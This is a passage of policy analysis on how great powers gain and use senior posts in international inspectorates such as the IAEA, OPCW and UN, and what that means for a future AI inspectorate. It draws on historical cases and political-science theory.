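Since 1964 the IAEA's heads of safeguards, first called Inspectors General, have come in turn from Australia, Switzerland, Austria, Switzerland, Canada, Switzerland, Belgium, Finland, Belgium, Finland and Italy. Massimo Aparo of Italy still held the post in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

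None of these seven countries has its own nuclear weapons, but Australia, Canada, Belgium and Italy are American allies, and Belgium and Italy host American nuclear weapons. No head in this period came from the Soviet bloc, Africa, Asia or Latin America. A government in Moscow or Tehran could see the list as one of Western officials, even though it contains no American.

A rough calculation suggests that the absence of nuclear powers is unlikely to be an accident. In June 2025, 311 of the agency's 1,136 regular professional staff, or 27 percent, were nationals of the five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. If the agency had drawn eleven heads at random from a staff with that composition, the chance of picking none of those nationals would be about 3 percent (0.73 to the eleventh power). The real appointments were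 not random, and the staff's composition was different in earlier decades. But four of the six deputies in mid-2025 came from permanent members, so the agency has not been generally reluctant to promote their nationals.

The appointees' experience explains part of the pattern. Olli Heinonen had spent nearly 30 years at the agency when he left in 2010, and his successor, Herman Nackaerts, had been his deputy and before that the head of safeguards inspections at the European Commission, the Deccan Herald reported. Aparo joined the safeguards department in 1997 and was acting director of the Iran office before he became head of the department, according to the IAEA's *Head of the Department of Safeguards*. He took over at short notice in 2018, when Tero Varjoranta left without explanation, as Business Standard's *UN nuclear agency appoints acting chief of inspections* recorded. These were natural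 choices on merit, but the United States, Britain and France also have many safeguards specialists, and none of them has headed the department.

Directors General also have a good reason not to choose a head of safeguards from a nuclear power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at civilian facilities that they choose to offer. An American or Russian head of safeguards would judge other countries' compliance with an obligation that neither America nor Russia has. The five also lose less by not holding the post, because the department seldom has anything important to report about them.

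No known published agreement among the powers reserves the safeguards post for other countries. Historians have documented the fights over the post of Director General, including the Soviet Union's bitter opposition to Eklund in 1961, much more fully than any bargaining over the deputies. The practice is most likely a habit that successive Directors General had good reason to keep. A future Director General could break it without violating the Statute.

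The separation also doesn't extend to posts below the head of the department. Jill Cooley, an American, directed the safeguards division that plans inspection methods, and Jacques Baute, a French weapons specialist, directed the division that manages safeguards information. The agency sometimes needs nationals of nuclear-weapon states, because inspectors who suspect work on a bomb have to recognise weapon designs, and those states may not share that knowledge with nationals of other states.

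### What the management post can affect

The American head of management is responsible for much of what inspectors depend on, but does not clear reports on a state's compliance. *Margaret Doane*, a biography from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists finance, personnel, information technology and general services among the duties Doane took on in October 2021. She had previously held the commission's highest career position, and earlier had been its main link to foreign regulators.

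Recruitment is the clearest example of how management can affect inspections without anyone altering a report. The technical departments know best whom they need, but management runs the hiring process, and inspections suffer if reactor specialists' posts are filled late. In June 2025 the IAEA had 199 vacancies among its 1,335 regular professional posts, up from 144 two years earlier, because budget constraints had delayed hiring. It also expected 30 professionals in the safeguards department to reach retirement age by 2027.

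Budgets and procurement work the same way. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua. Someone has to fund this work and approve the contracts. The Board sets the overall budget, the Director General can overrule a deputy, and colleagues in the safeguards department would see if a head of management tried to underfund one country's inspections. It would be easier to disguise a general cut as an effort to save money.

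Information systems are more sensitive, because whoever administers a network may be able to see what is on it. Safeguards has its own information division, which reduces the risk. How much depends on details such as who holds administrators' passwords and who investigates leaks. These possibilities follow from the Department of Management's duties and are not accusations against the Americans who have run it.

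Governments have other ways to place their nationals in the agency. Sixteen governments, including the United States, China and Russia, had arrangements to fund junior professional officers, and member states paid for 57 of these officers in the two years to June 2025. Governments also lend the agency experts free of charge. A junior specialist in the division handling an inspection may learn more about it than a Deputy Director General who works on something else.

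### What Yukiya Amano told the Americans

The best-known document on bargaining over the IAEA's senior posts is an American diplomatic cable of October 2009, which WikiLeaks released in 2010. Glyn Davies, the American ambassador to the agency, had met Yukiya Amano, the Japanese diplomat about to become Director General. According to the cable, Amano said he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", from high-level personnel appointments to the handling of Iran's suspected weapons programme. He also reminded Davies that he would need to make concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be fair-minded and independent.

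The wording comes from an American diplomat's summary, not a transcript. Diplomats like to report that a meeting went well, and a new Director General has good reason to reassure the agency's largest contributor. The diplomat does not name a post or a candidate in the passage.

The timing also rules out the simplest bargain, because Amano no longer needed American support to win his first term. The Board had elected him in July 2009 and the General Conference had confirmed him in September. He might have promised something earlier, or hoped for support for a second term, but the cable does not show either. In another leaked cable, from July, American diplomats described the months before he took office as a chance to shape his thinking, so they evidently believed they could still influence him after the vote.

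Amano's later appointments are inconclusive. In September 2010 he notified the Board of four new deputies, including Nackaerts as head of safeguards. David Waller, an American, continued to run management, but he had already done so throughout the tenure of Mohamed ElBaradei, whose reappointment the United States tried to prevent in 2005. American control of the management post therefore did not depend on the Director General being friendly to the United States.

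The cable is good evidence that American officials considered senior appointments important enough to raise alongside Iran, and that they believed Amano agreed with them, but it does little to show that he let them choose anyone. It still harmed his reputation, because critics of the agency's reports on Iran later cited it as a sign of bias.

### The chemical weapons and test-ban organisations

At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Verification Division examines states' declarations and plans inspections, and the Inspectorate Division sends out the teams. The first head of the Inspectorate was Ichiro Akiyama, a retired Japanese general. Heads of Verification have included Ron Manley of Britain, Horst Reeps of Germany and Philippe Denier of France.

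Officials from two permanent members have thus held a job comparable to one that their countries have never held at the IAEA. For this treaty, however, the relevant test is how large a chemical stockpile a state declared, not whether it has nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia declared by far the largest stocks, so they had the most for inspectors to check, and Manley, Reeps and Denier all came from other countries. A Mexican diplomat, Santiago Oñate, led the team that the OPCW set up in 2018 to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

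A country can also lose its hold on a post. At the OPCW, an Australian and then two Britons served as Deputy Director-General, the second-highest post, followed by nationals of Sri Lanka, India and Cameroon. The OPCW normally limits staff to seven years' service, which creates frequent openings, although a state can fill each opening with another of its nationals, as has happened at the UN.

The test-ban organisation has gone furthest in giving great powers technical posts. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its preparatory commission in Vienna operates a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Two Russians, Boris Kvok and Oleg Rozhkov, have directed the commission's on-site inspection division, and an American, Randy Bell, has directed the data centre that analyses the sensors' signals. Nationals of Mexico, Costa Rica, Egypt,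 Burkina Faso, Turkey and Niger have also led technical divisions there.

This is less of a risk than it would be at the IAEA, because the treaty leaves the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear explosion to the member states, which receive the data and can run their own analyses. Until the treaty is in force, the inspection division can only train and hold exercises, so neither Russian director ever oversaw a real inspection. Once it is in force, an inspection would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council. It is less risky for nationals of great powers to hold technical posts in a body whose members all see the raw data than in one whose secretariat draws the conclusion.

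The separation at the IAEA is therefore not a general feature of arms inspection. An AI inspectorate could still use it as a model, but unlike at the IAEA, the United States and China would be among the states with the most to inspect.

### Refusing an inspector

A state with no senior post can still influence who inspects it. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the Director General tells a state the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each proposed inspector, and the state has 30 days to reply. If it refuses, the agency must propose somebody else. A state that accepts an inspector may also withdraw its consent later. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer them to the Board. States that have adopted the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access, have three months to object, and a state that doesn't reply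 is considered to have accepted the inspector. The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties also let states object to proposed inspectors.

Iran has used this right more than once. In 2006 it demanded the removal of Chris Charlier, the Belgian who led the inspections there. It barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions, and two more in 2010. In September 2023 it withdrew its consent to several others. Grossi condemned this step as unprecedented and said Iran had now excluded about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it, including experts on uranium enrichment.

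In the agency's June 2025 count, Iran had seven nationals on the professional staff, none above the middle grades. By refusing inspectors, it still deprived the agency of knowledge of particular plants that replacements would need years to acquire. A state can use the right to refuse inspectors to exclude those of a hostile nationality or those who have proved too effective, and the agreement does not require it to give its reason.

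A state's right to refuse inspectors has limits that a senior post does not. The state can exclude inspectors only from its own territory. It cannot choose their replacements or stop the excluded inspectors from working in Vienna on satellite images of its sites. Refusals also leave a record, which the Director General can put before the Board.

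## Why a post might buy acceptance, and whether it has

Most governments would value having one of their nationals in a senior post at headquarters for years more than being able to keep a single inspector out of their territory. The case for granting such posts is that the other members cannot make the United States or China join an AI inspectorate, and without those two the inspectors would have no access to the most advanced developers. In granting a deputy's post, the other members would have to pay one salary and accept some unease. If the post persuades a great power to join, pay and open its sites, even a somewhat compromised inspectorate might learn more than an impartial one that neither power had joined.

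### Trading control over departments

Theories of delegation usually treat member states as joint employers of the secretariat, which can play them off against each other when they disagree. Kleine (2013) argues in *Trading Control* that disagreement can instead help states control the secretariat. If two governments care about different parts of an organisation's work, each can back the other on the matter the other cares about most, as legislators do when they trade votes.

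Such deals are fragile because the favours are done at different times. A government that has received its favour may lose office, and its successor may refuse to return it. Kleine argues that states solve this problem by letting each other dominate whole divisions, or "national chiefdoms". A state whose nationals run the division for a subject can stop unwelcome proposals there, whatever later governments elsewhere decide.

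Suppose state A values control of division 1 at 8 and of division 2 at 2, while state B values them the other way round. If they share both divisions equally, each gets 5, which is half of 8 plus half of 2. If A takes division 1 and B takes division 2, each gets 8.

Now suppose that division 1 writes an inspectorate's findings, and that both states value it at 8 and division 2 at 2. Sharing both divisions still gives each state 5. If A takes division 1 and B takes division 2, A gets 8 and B gets 2. The total is 10 either way, so one state can gain only what the other loses.

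An AI inspectorate would be close to the second case, because its findings are the reason for having it. Slightly different priorities would help only if one state compensated the other. If B valued the findings at 6 and the other division at 4, giving A the findings would raise A from 5 to 8 and lower B from 5 to 4. B would agree only if A offered it something worth at least 1, and A could give up to 3 without ending up worse off.

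The two powers could also restore the full gain by dividing control of the findings between them. If each valued control of the reports on its own developer at 8 and of those on its rival's at 2, each could control the reports on its own developer and get 8. This would satisfy both governments, but the other members would receive reports on the two most important states from those states' own nationals. The more a power wants honest reports on its rival, the less attractive it would find this deal.

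Kleine's main evidence comes from the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU). Each member state nominates one commissioner, and the EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. But commissioners long filled their private offices mainly with compatriots, through whom governments objected to proposals that the staff were still drafting. States also sought the portfolios they cared about most. Germany and Britain, which paid more into the EU budget than they got back, dominated the budget department. Expertise does not explain the pattern well, since governments preferred prominent politicians to specialists. Kleine also cites Robert Thomson's study of 70 legislative proposals from 1996 to 2000, in which the Commission's position tended to be closer to that of the responsible commissioner's home state.

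This is good evidence that posts bring influence. Kleine did not test whether states with the portfolios they wanted complied more readily with EU law, so the study isn't evidence that posts also bring acceptance.

The distribution of posts at the IAEA looks like a trade of this kind. The United States, the largest contributor, holds the department that manages the money, and Russia, a major exporter of reactors, holds the one that advises on nuclear power. Neither holds the safeguards department, although safeguards matter a great deal to both. Kleine describes similar restraint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where by tacit agreement nobody chairs a committee on a subject in which their own country has strong interests. An Australian or a Swiss, for example, would not chair the committee on agriculture.

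Kleine suggests that the WTO offers fewer opportunities for members to make deals because its work is narrower and its members are more sharply divided. Alternatively, its secretariat may have too little discretion to be worth controlling. An AI inspectorate would also have narrow work and divided members, but its staff would have considerable discretion. The great powers would therefore have good reason to want control but little to offer in exchange.

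### Privileges as the price of participation

*Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) argues that a powerful state with attractive alternatives to cooperating cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would severely damage its interests. Members therefore reach an unspoken bargain. In ordinary times, weaker states have more formal control than their power alone would bring them. When a matter strongly affects a powerful state, the others let it take control temporarily.

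In the AI case, both powers would have good alternatives to joining. Each could use its own intelligence services to watch the other's developers without letting inspectors into its own. On Stone's account, the other members would have to offer each power some privilege to make joining worthwhile.

Under this bargain, meddling has to carry some penalty for a powerful state, usually bad publicity, or it becomes routine. If the penalty is too heavy, the state may disengage, and if the organisation serves the powerful too openly, weaker states will leave. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* cites the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as a body so tilted towards American preferences that it has lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world.

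Bad publicity may also deter less than it once did. In allAfrica's *The Race for a New UN Chief* (2026), Ian Johnstone, who once worked in the Secretary-General's office, writes that Presidents Trump and Putin appear not to care much about the reputational damage from bypassing the selection process. If the same is true of inspections, one of Stone's two limits on meddling would be weak.

A reserved post fits awkwardly with Stone's bargain, which involves temporary control in exceptional cases, because the holder is there every day, even when nothing important to the home state is at stake. The post would be valuable to a great power mainly as a channel ready for an emergency. In an inspectorate, the emergency would be a draft finding against that power, which is when the other members most need the staff to be independent.

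Stone also observes that informal influence works less well on bodies with judicial powers, because they have to justify their decisions with legal reasoning. An inspectorate that had to give written reasons for every finding would be harder to influence, but a post in it would give a government that wanted influence less reason to accept the inspectorate.

### A contest for influence

Urpelainen (2012), in *Unilateral Influence on International Bureaucrats*, sees a contest between governments rather than the trade Kleine sees. Governments can reward or punish individual officials to bend an organisation towards their own interests. When several do so, they spend resources competing with one another. Some states may refuse to give the organisation any authority because they expect others to have too much influence over it. States may also limit its autonomy even though this leads to worse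 policies.

The most serious objection to using posts to win acceptance is that a post for one state might put off others. An American deputy might make the United States more willing to join an AI inspectorate and China less willing. Giving China a post as well might satisfy both but drive away states with no realistic prospect of getting one.

Kleine (2018), in *Keeping tabs on your cooperating partners*, replies that one state's influence is not always another's loss. Much of the harm comes from suspicion. Governments that cannot see what a rival's nationals are doing inside an organisation assume the worst and increase their own efforts to influence it, much as states do in an arms race. Coalition governments have a similar problem, and parties sometimes deal with it by placing one of their own as a junior minister under another party's minister. Kleine argues that, for the same reason,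 senior international officials suspected of bias towards one state often have deputies with the opposite bias.

On this view, a government may want a post mainly because its rival has one. American officials gave much the same reason in 1972 for wanting an American near Waldheim. Kleine's solution deals with suspicion, but it does not remove the conflict in the second numerical example, because two states that could watch each other perfectly would still both want control of the findings.

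### What a post can supply

A post can help win a government over in at least five ways, most of which do not require any influence over findings.

A senior post can reassure a government by giving it a compatriot who sees how the staff treat its companies, but only if the government believes that official. An American deputy with no ties to the administration in office might report that the inspectors were fair and change nobody's mind in Washington. A close associate of the president would be more convincing there but would worry every other member.

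Early information is more useful to a government and carries more risk. A state that learns of a problem months before the board does can correct it, prepare a reply or hide the evidence. Kleine quotes a former member of a European commissioner's private office who wrote that the job required being "a kind of internal spy". As early as 1967, German officials noted that other countries made better use of their commissioners, and urged Germany to do the same so that it could raise its concerns about proposals. An inspectorate official who passed confidential evidence to their home state would be breaking the rules, whatever the government did with it.

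A senior post can bring a government prestige even if its holder has no access to evidence. Having an under-secretary at the League of Nations marked a government as a great power, and having a deputy in charge of an AI inspectorate's buildings could do the same. Prestige may help persuade a government to join, but it is hard to believe that a government would accept a damaging finding about its leading AI company for the sake of a title.

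A post can also help a government defend the organisation at home. According to Kleine, small EU states have fought hard to keep "their" commissioners, although they usually favour an independent Commission. An American official defending Morse's nomination made a similar point to Waldheim about Congress. This matters most when a government is deciding whether to join and fund the organisation, since legislatures often have to approve treaties and budgets.

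Finally, a senior official can explain the organisation to their home government. Knowing both the inspectors' methods and the officials in the capital, they can tell those officials that a request for records is routine, or that a threat to expel inspectors will backfire. They can do this openly and without taking instructions. A liaison office could do much of this too, although the capital would probably return a deputy's calls faster.

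Of the benefits a senior post might offer a government, only reassurance and early information depend on being close to the inspections, and other members have most reason to fear early information. If a government mainly wants prestige or something to show its legislature, the other members could offer it a post far from the evidence. If it will accept only the department that drafts findings, that suggests it wants reassurance or early information.

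### American membership and payments

The United States is the clearest test of whether posts secure cooperation, because it holds more of them than any other state. Americans accounted for twelve of the thirty repeatedly held UN posts in the 2024 count, including the head of political affairs. During President Trump's second term, the United States has nevertheless left several UN bodies and withheld large sums from the UN itself.

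In early 2025 the president ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), the Human Rights Council and the agency for Palestinian refugees. The United States has since left WHO and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. In January 2026 the president told American agencies to stop participating in or funding 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities (Congressional Research Service, *United Nations Issues*, 2026). The United States remains in the Security Council, the General Assembly and eleven of the UN's fifteen specialised agencies.

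The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, includes UN Women and the climate convention among its examples of these withdrawals, but not UNICEF or the World Food Programme, which Americans have led for decades. This could mean that having an American head makes withdrawal less likely, or that the United States sought to lead bodies whose work it already valued.

The United States must pay 22 percent of the UN's regular budget ($3.45 billion in 2026) and about 26 percent of the peacekeeping budget. It paid nothing in 2025 and $160 million in February 2026, according to the Associated Press' *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026). By the end of April it owed $2.04 billion to the regular budget, 73 percent of all members' unpaid contributions, and $2.25 billion for peacekeeping.

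In September the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). At the end of that month it still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. Its peacekeeping debt had grown since April despite the payment.

Some of the debt is older than this administration. Congress capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25 percent in 1994, below what the UN charges, and the difference adds to the arrears every year. The United States also pays some international bodies about a year late, a practice that dates from withholdings under President Reagan. In 2025 it refused to pay anything, a much sharper break from past practice.

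Americans held senior posts when the United States paid most of its dues, when it paid nothing and when it resumed partial payment, so holding the posts cannot explain the changes in payment. The threat of losing a vote explains the September payment better. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member whose arrears reach two years' contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly. KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*, a Reuters story from August, reported experts' warnings that the United States could lose its vote in January. After the payment, a UN spokesman said the country was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027.

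The administration's conditions for paying its arrears also suggest that posts were not its main concern. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) states that in April 2026 the administration reportedly offered to pay a "significant" part of them if the Secretary-General made reforms that included changes to the UN pension system and further cuts to senior posts. The reported terms did not specify whose posts should go, so the administration may have expected to keep the American ones. Even so, a government that saw senior posts as the main return on its dues would be unlikely to ask for fewer of them.

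Congress has likewise bargained over money and oversight. In the late 1990s, when the United States was close to losing its vote, the Helms–Biden agreement tied payment of American arrears to reforms and led to a lower American share of the regular budget. For 2026, Congress told the State Department to get written agreements giving American auditors access to the financial data of each organisation that receives American money. The department reported in June that no UN entity had signed one. Having Americans in senior posts evidently did not reassure Congress enough to drop the demand.

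China's record supports the same conclusion. It had one post in the 2024 count, and its share of the regular budget is 20 percent. It pays its dues in full, though months late, according to JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights* (2026). China, with far fewer reserved posts, has therefore been the more reliable payer in recent years, although two countries are too few to establish a pattern.

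The other two forms of acceptance hardly arise in the American case, because most UN departments led by Americans do not inspect anything in the United States or judge whether it has kept an agreement. The founders of an AI inspectorate therefore cannot infer from US withdrawals and arrears how an American administration would react to inspectors at a company's data centre or to a finding that the company had broken the rules.

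### Russia and the IAEA's reports on Ukraine

Russia's case is a closer test of whether a state with a post accepts unwelcome reports. Throughout the war in Ukraine, Russia has remained a member of the IAEA and kept its customary post at the head of the Department of Nuclear Energy. It also let agency staff into the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in September 2022, six months after seizing it. It has been less cooperative in responding to the agency's reports on the plant.

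Director General Rafael Grossi's September 2026 report on nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine described a serious deterioration at Zaporizhzhia. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called the report politically biased and said it did not reflect the real situation around the plant. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), Zakharova complained that Grossi was still avoiding directly acknowledging that Ukraine was responsible for attacking the plant, killing its employees and trying to cut off its power.

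Having a Russian deputy in Vienna did not stop the Russian government from attacking the Director General's impartiality. But this is only limited evidence that such a post fails to buy acceptance. The Department of Nuclear Energy does not carry out inspections, so its head could not easily vouch for the report. The agency also suspended the holder, Mikhail Chudakov, before it chose a successor in November, and he may already have lost any role he had in explaining its work to Moscow. Russia was objecting mainly to the failure to blame Ukraine, not rejecting a formal finding that it had broken a safeguards agreement.

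Two months after Zakharova's statement, Grossi proposed another Russian for the same post. Russia did not lose its customary position by attacking the agency's report, just as the United States did not lose the headship of UN political affairs over arrears of more than $4 billion. If a government expects to keep a post however it behaves, the post gives it no reason to behave better. League under-secretaries did lose their posts when their states left, but even that did not stop Germany, Italy or Japan from leaving.

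### Why the cases cannot settle the question

Neither case can show what the United States or Russia would have done without its posts. The United States might have left more UN bodies, or Russia might have refused to let agency staff into Zaporizhzhia. Comparing these two states with countries that have no posts would be misleading.

States get posts because they are important, and important states can also defy international organisations with fewer consequences. Comparing post-holders with other states can therefore understate how much posts increase compliance. Suppose that small states without posts comply with 80 percent of unwelcome decisions, while a great power would comply with 40 percent without a post and 55 percent with one. The post raises the great power's compliance by 15 percentage points, but an observer who compared post-holders with everyone else would see 55 percent against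 80 and might conclude that posts make states less cooperative.

Bias can also make a post's effect look larger than it is. A government that already likes an organisation is more likely to fund it generously and to lobby for its leadership, so its payments may look like a result of the post even if it would have paid anyway. This may be true of the money the United States has given UNICEF under American heads.

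Better evidence would come from cases in which a state gained or lost a post for reasons unrelated to its attitude towards the organisation. For example, a term limit might force out a British deputy, and the successor might come from another country. Researchers could then compare Britain's payments and cooperation before and after the change with those of similar states over the same years. Great powers' posts seldom provide such a test, because the successor usually comes from the same country. When a great power does lose a post, a quarrel with the organisation may have caused both the loss and any change in the state's conduct.

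The American and Russian cases show that having a reserved post is not enough to make a great power pay its dues or respect the body's reports. A post may still sometimes persuade a hesitant government to join or stay. Such an effect would be hard to detect, because the government would simply have remained a member.

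## How a senior official can change a finding

A government that wins a senior post in an inspectorate also places one of its nationals close to the evidence. That official rarely needs to falsify anything to change a finding, because a finding depends on many smaller decisions, most of which a competent person could defend either way. If an American headed the inspections department of an AI inspectorate, and an American developer had secretly trained a model with more computing power than the agreement allows, the department head could use those decisions to influence the finding. A Chinese deputy would have the same opportunities if the developer were Chinese.

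### From choosing sites to reporting

The deputy's best opportunity to change a finding comes before there is any evidence, when the inspectorate decides which sites to visit. Suppose one of a country's forty large data centres is breaking the rules, and the inspectorate can visit ten a year. If it chooses them at random, it has a 25 percent chance of visiting that centre in any year and a 58 percent chance over three years. A deputy who approves the annual plan can reduce both figures to zero, without suppressing any finding, by arguing that other sites carry more risk.

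The deputy can also influence staffing, for instance by sending the best analyst to another country. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985) describes how Gely Dneprovsky, a director of personnel in Geneva, could hire temporary staff without approval from New York. He used this power to move Soviet nationals and their allies into key jobs on short contracts, and they could then apply for the permanent posts as internal candidates. When a KGB officer in a senior political post went home for a year, a Spanish manual labourer working under Soviet supervision filled in and held the post for him. American intelligence agencies wrote this account of a Cold War adversary and gave few sources, so its anecdotes deserve more caution than its general description of the Soviet system.

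At the inspection stage, the deputy can do the most harm by warning the home government, which takes one conversation and leaves no trace in the inspectorate's files. A developer that knows when inspectors are coming can move work elsewhere. According to the Senate committee, the Soviet mission to the UN reviewed the work of every Soviet employee, so it learned of the secretariat's proposals while they were still easy to change. The conference services office, which Soviet staff dominated, gave Soviet diplomats the advance copies of speeches that were meant for the interpreters. Nobody in that office had any say over the speeches, so even a post with no authority over findings can supply warnings.

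When the evidence reaches headquarters, the deputy can delay the finding. If the analysts notice that a data centre used far more electricity than its declared training runs would require, the deputy can ask for a second method of analysis, then an outside laboratory's opinion, then another chance for the developer to explain. A careful manager might make any of these requests, and sometimes should. But AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a finding that arrives a year late may concern a model that hardly anyone still uses, and the board will have less reason to act on it.

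Wording matters as much as timing. The analysts might write that the developer exceeded the computing limit. The deputy might prefer that the inspectorate could not reconcile the developer's declaration with its electricity records, or merely that some records remain incomplete. All three could be true, but only the analysts' version states a breach.

According to the Senate committee, Soviet staff influenced UN documents at this stage, including papers for the General Assembly's special sessions on disarmament. A paper for a 1983 trade and development conference distorted the comparison between Soviet and Western aid so badly that the United States protested. These were political documents with no measurements to check them against, whereas an inspectorate's analysts would know what their data showed and notice if a draft no longer reflected it.

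Withholding clearance is the surest method, since a draft the deputy never approves may not reach the head of the inspectorate. It is also the easiest to expose, because everyone who worked on the draft knows it exists and can ask what happened to it. A deputy who fears discovery has reason to interfere earlier, when few colleagues know there is anything to find, though early interference is less certain to work.

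After clearance, someone still decides what busy delegates will read. In the 1980s a Soviet Under-Secretary-General, Viacheslav Ustinov, supervised a UN digest of world news for staff and delegations. The Senate committee's analysts found that it was biased against the United States and carried no unfavourable coverage of the Soviet Union, although its editors worked from genuine press reports. A deputy could mislead the board in the same way by choosing which five of thirty anomalies to mention in a summary.

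Most of these opportunities come from running the inspections department. A deputy for management, which is the post Americans hold at the IAEA, would have no draft to soften, but could still learn of an inspection from travel bookings and pass on a warning.

### Following orders and anticipating them

A senior official may soften a draft because the home government asked for it, because they sincerely find the home state's explanation convincing, or because they expect trouble at home if they propose harsher wording. The drafts would look alike, but the causes call for different precautions. A ban on taking instructions, such as the one in Article 100 of the UN Charter, addresses only the first cause.

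The best-known account of direct orders comes from Arkady Shevchenko, who was Under-Secretary-General for Political and Security Council Affairs. His post was the successor to the one that Trygve Lie gave to a Soviet diplomat in 1946. On 11 April 1978 a UN spokesman announced that Shevchenko was staying away from the office and had mentioned differences with his government. The Independent's *Obituary* calls him the highest-ranking Soviet diplomat to defect during the Cold War.

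In *Spying at the U.N.*, Sciolino (1985) reported for the *New York Times* on the memoir in which Shevchenko described his UN job. He often attended the Soviet mission's morning briefings, where he received explicit instructions on how to do his UN work. By his account, his duties included getting Soviet propaganda into secretariat reports and using his influence to help intelligence agents. He wrote that every Soviet national who took the UN's oath "must commit perjury", because each had already promised Moscow to use the job to serve Soviet interests.

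Shevchenko had reasons to make his former employers look bad, and he had secretly passed information to the CIA before he defected. But UN officials and diplomats who had known him told Sciolino that the book contained few surprises, and that the first loyalty of Soviet-bloc staff had long been an open secret. The Senate committee's description matches his, though the two are not fully independent, because American intelligence had debriefed him. His case also shows that the holder of a reserved post can work for a government other than the one that obtained it, since he was working for the United States during part of his time as the Soviet Union's most senior official at the UN.

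Wu Hongbo's case looks more like loyalty than obedience. Wu, a Chinese diplomat, headed the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which supports an annual forum on indigenous issues. On 26 April 2017, UN security officers removed Dolkun Isa, an activist for China's Uyghur minority, from UN headquarters during the forum. According to Human Rights Watch's *China's Rights Abuses Infect UN* (2017), Isa had full accreditation and the officers gave no reason.

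After leaving the UN, Wu explained the decision in a televised speech. UNPO's *Politics & Diplomacy* (2019) reports that he admitted representing Chinese state interests in his UN post and using his authority to have Isa expelled. UNPO, an association of unrepresented peoples, was an interested party because Isa was its vice-president. McCaul, a Republican congressman campaigning against Chinese influence, interprets the remarks the same way in *It's Time to Stop the Chinese Communist Party's Shadow Campaign for Power* but adds no further evidence.

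The reported remarks do not show that anyone in Beijing told Wu to remove Isa. But Wu, by then a former official, volunteered the story on television, evidently expecting the audience to approve, and an official with that attitude may not need instructions. Wu controlled who could enter a building and speak; he did not alter a report. In an AI inspectorate, a senior official might similarly refuse to let a developer's former employee give evidence, which could change a finding before anyone drafted it.

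One case does not show how Chinese officials behave in general. *Countering China's U.N. Influence* (Schaefer 2022), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that China demands that its nationals at the UN support its policies. Jeffrey Feltman, an American who ran the UN's political department from 2012 to 2018 and had Chinese junior officers on his staff, is more cautious. In *China's Expanding Influence at the United Nations* (Feltman 2020), he guesses that their impartiality was mixed, as it was among staff from many countries. He also describes Huang Xia, a career Chinese diplomat who became the UN's envoy to the Great Lakes region of Africa in 2019, partly because China lobbied for him. Huang reportedly took care to present himself as the UN's representative and not Beijing's, and UN staff thought highly of his first year's work.

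Shared outlook is harder to document than orders or loyalty, because the official doesn't experience it as bias. An American deputy who had spent twenty years with American technology companies would know that their records are usually untidy. The deputy might see a gap in an American developer's logs as carelessness but the same gap in a Chinese developer's logs as concealment, and sincerely believe both judgements. A Chinese deputy might make the opposite mistake, also based on real experience.

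### What a home state can do to its own nationals

The Soviet Union controlled its officials through their pay and careers. According to the Senate committee, 773 Soviet nationals worked in the UN system in 1984, including 69 at the IAEA. Moscow seconded them, so they remained government employees and rotated between international jobs and Soviet ministries. Each gave their whole UN salary to a clerk at the Soviet mission and received back what a Soviet diplomat of the same rank earned, plus 10 percent. The committee estimated that the mission gained about $20 million a year this way.

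The mission also evaluated Soviet employees' work, and each of them wrote an annual report that included an estimate of how useful their UN post was to the Soviet operation. An official who put the UN first would therefore have had to explain this to the people who decided their next job. Few governments could run such a system today, but control over an official's next job is enough to make a seconded deputy cautious.

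Western governments had milder versions. Sciolino reported that West Germany and Japan topped up the UN salaries of employees they had lent, although UN staff rules forbade outside pay, and that the United States compensated its employees for any financial loss when they returned to government service. There was no evidence that these employees served their governments while at the UN, but one Western ambassador said it was natural for a country's nationals to report back on what was happening there. The ambassador conceded that lobbying for posts was wrong but said everybody did it.

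The United States went much further in the early 1950s. A Senate subcommittee investigating Communism questioned American employees of the UN, and Lie dismissed several who invoked their constitutional right against self-incrimination and refused to answer. In January 1953 President Truman's Executive Order 10422 set up loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or had applied to. The American government passed the results to the Secretary-General, who still formally decided whom to employ. Lie also let FBI agents work inside UN headquarters.

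The UN's administrative tribunal ruled in favour of eleven of the dismissed staff, with awards totalling about $180,000. The American government opposed payment, but the International Court of Justice advised in July 1954, by nine votes to three, that the General Assembly had no right to refuse to pay. The loyalty investigations lasted until the 1980s, when American federal courts held them unconstitutional.

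The loyalty programme could have influenced what Americans at the UN wrote, even though it did not order anyone to change a document. An official who feared an investigation had reason to avoid any position that might look sympathetic to Communism. A security clearance could have a similar effect on an American deputy in an AI inspectorate. The deputy might need one to read intelligence about Chinese developers, and the American government could withdraw it without giving the inspectorate a reason.

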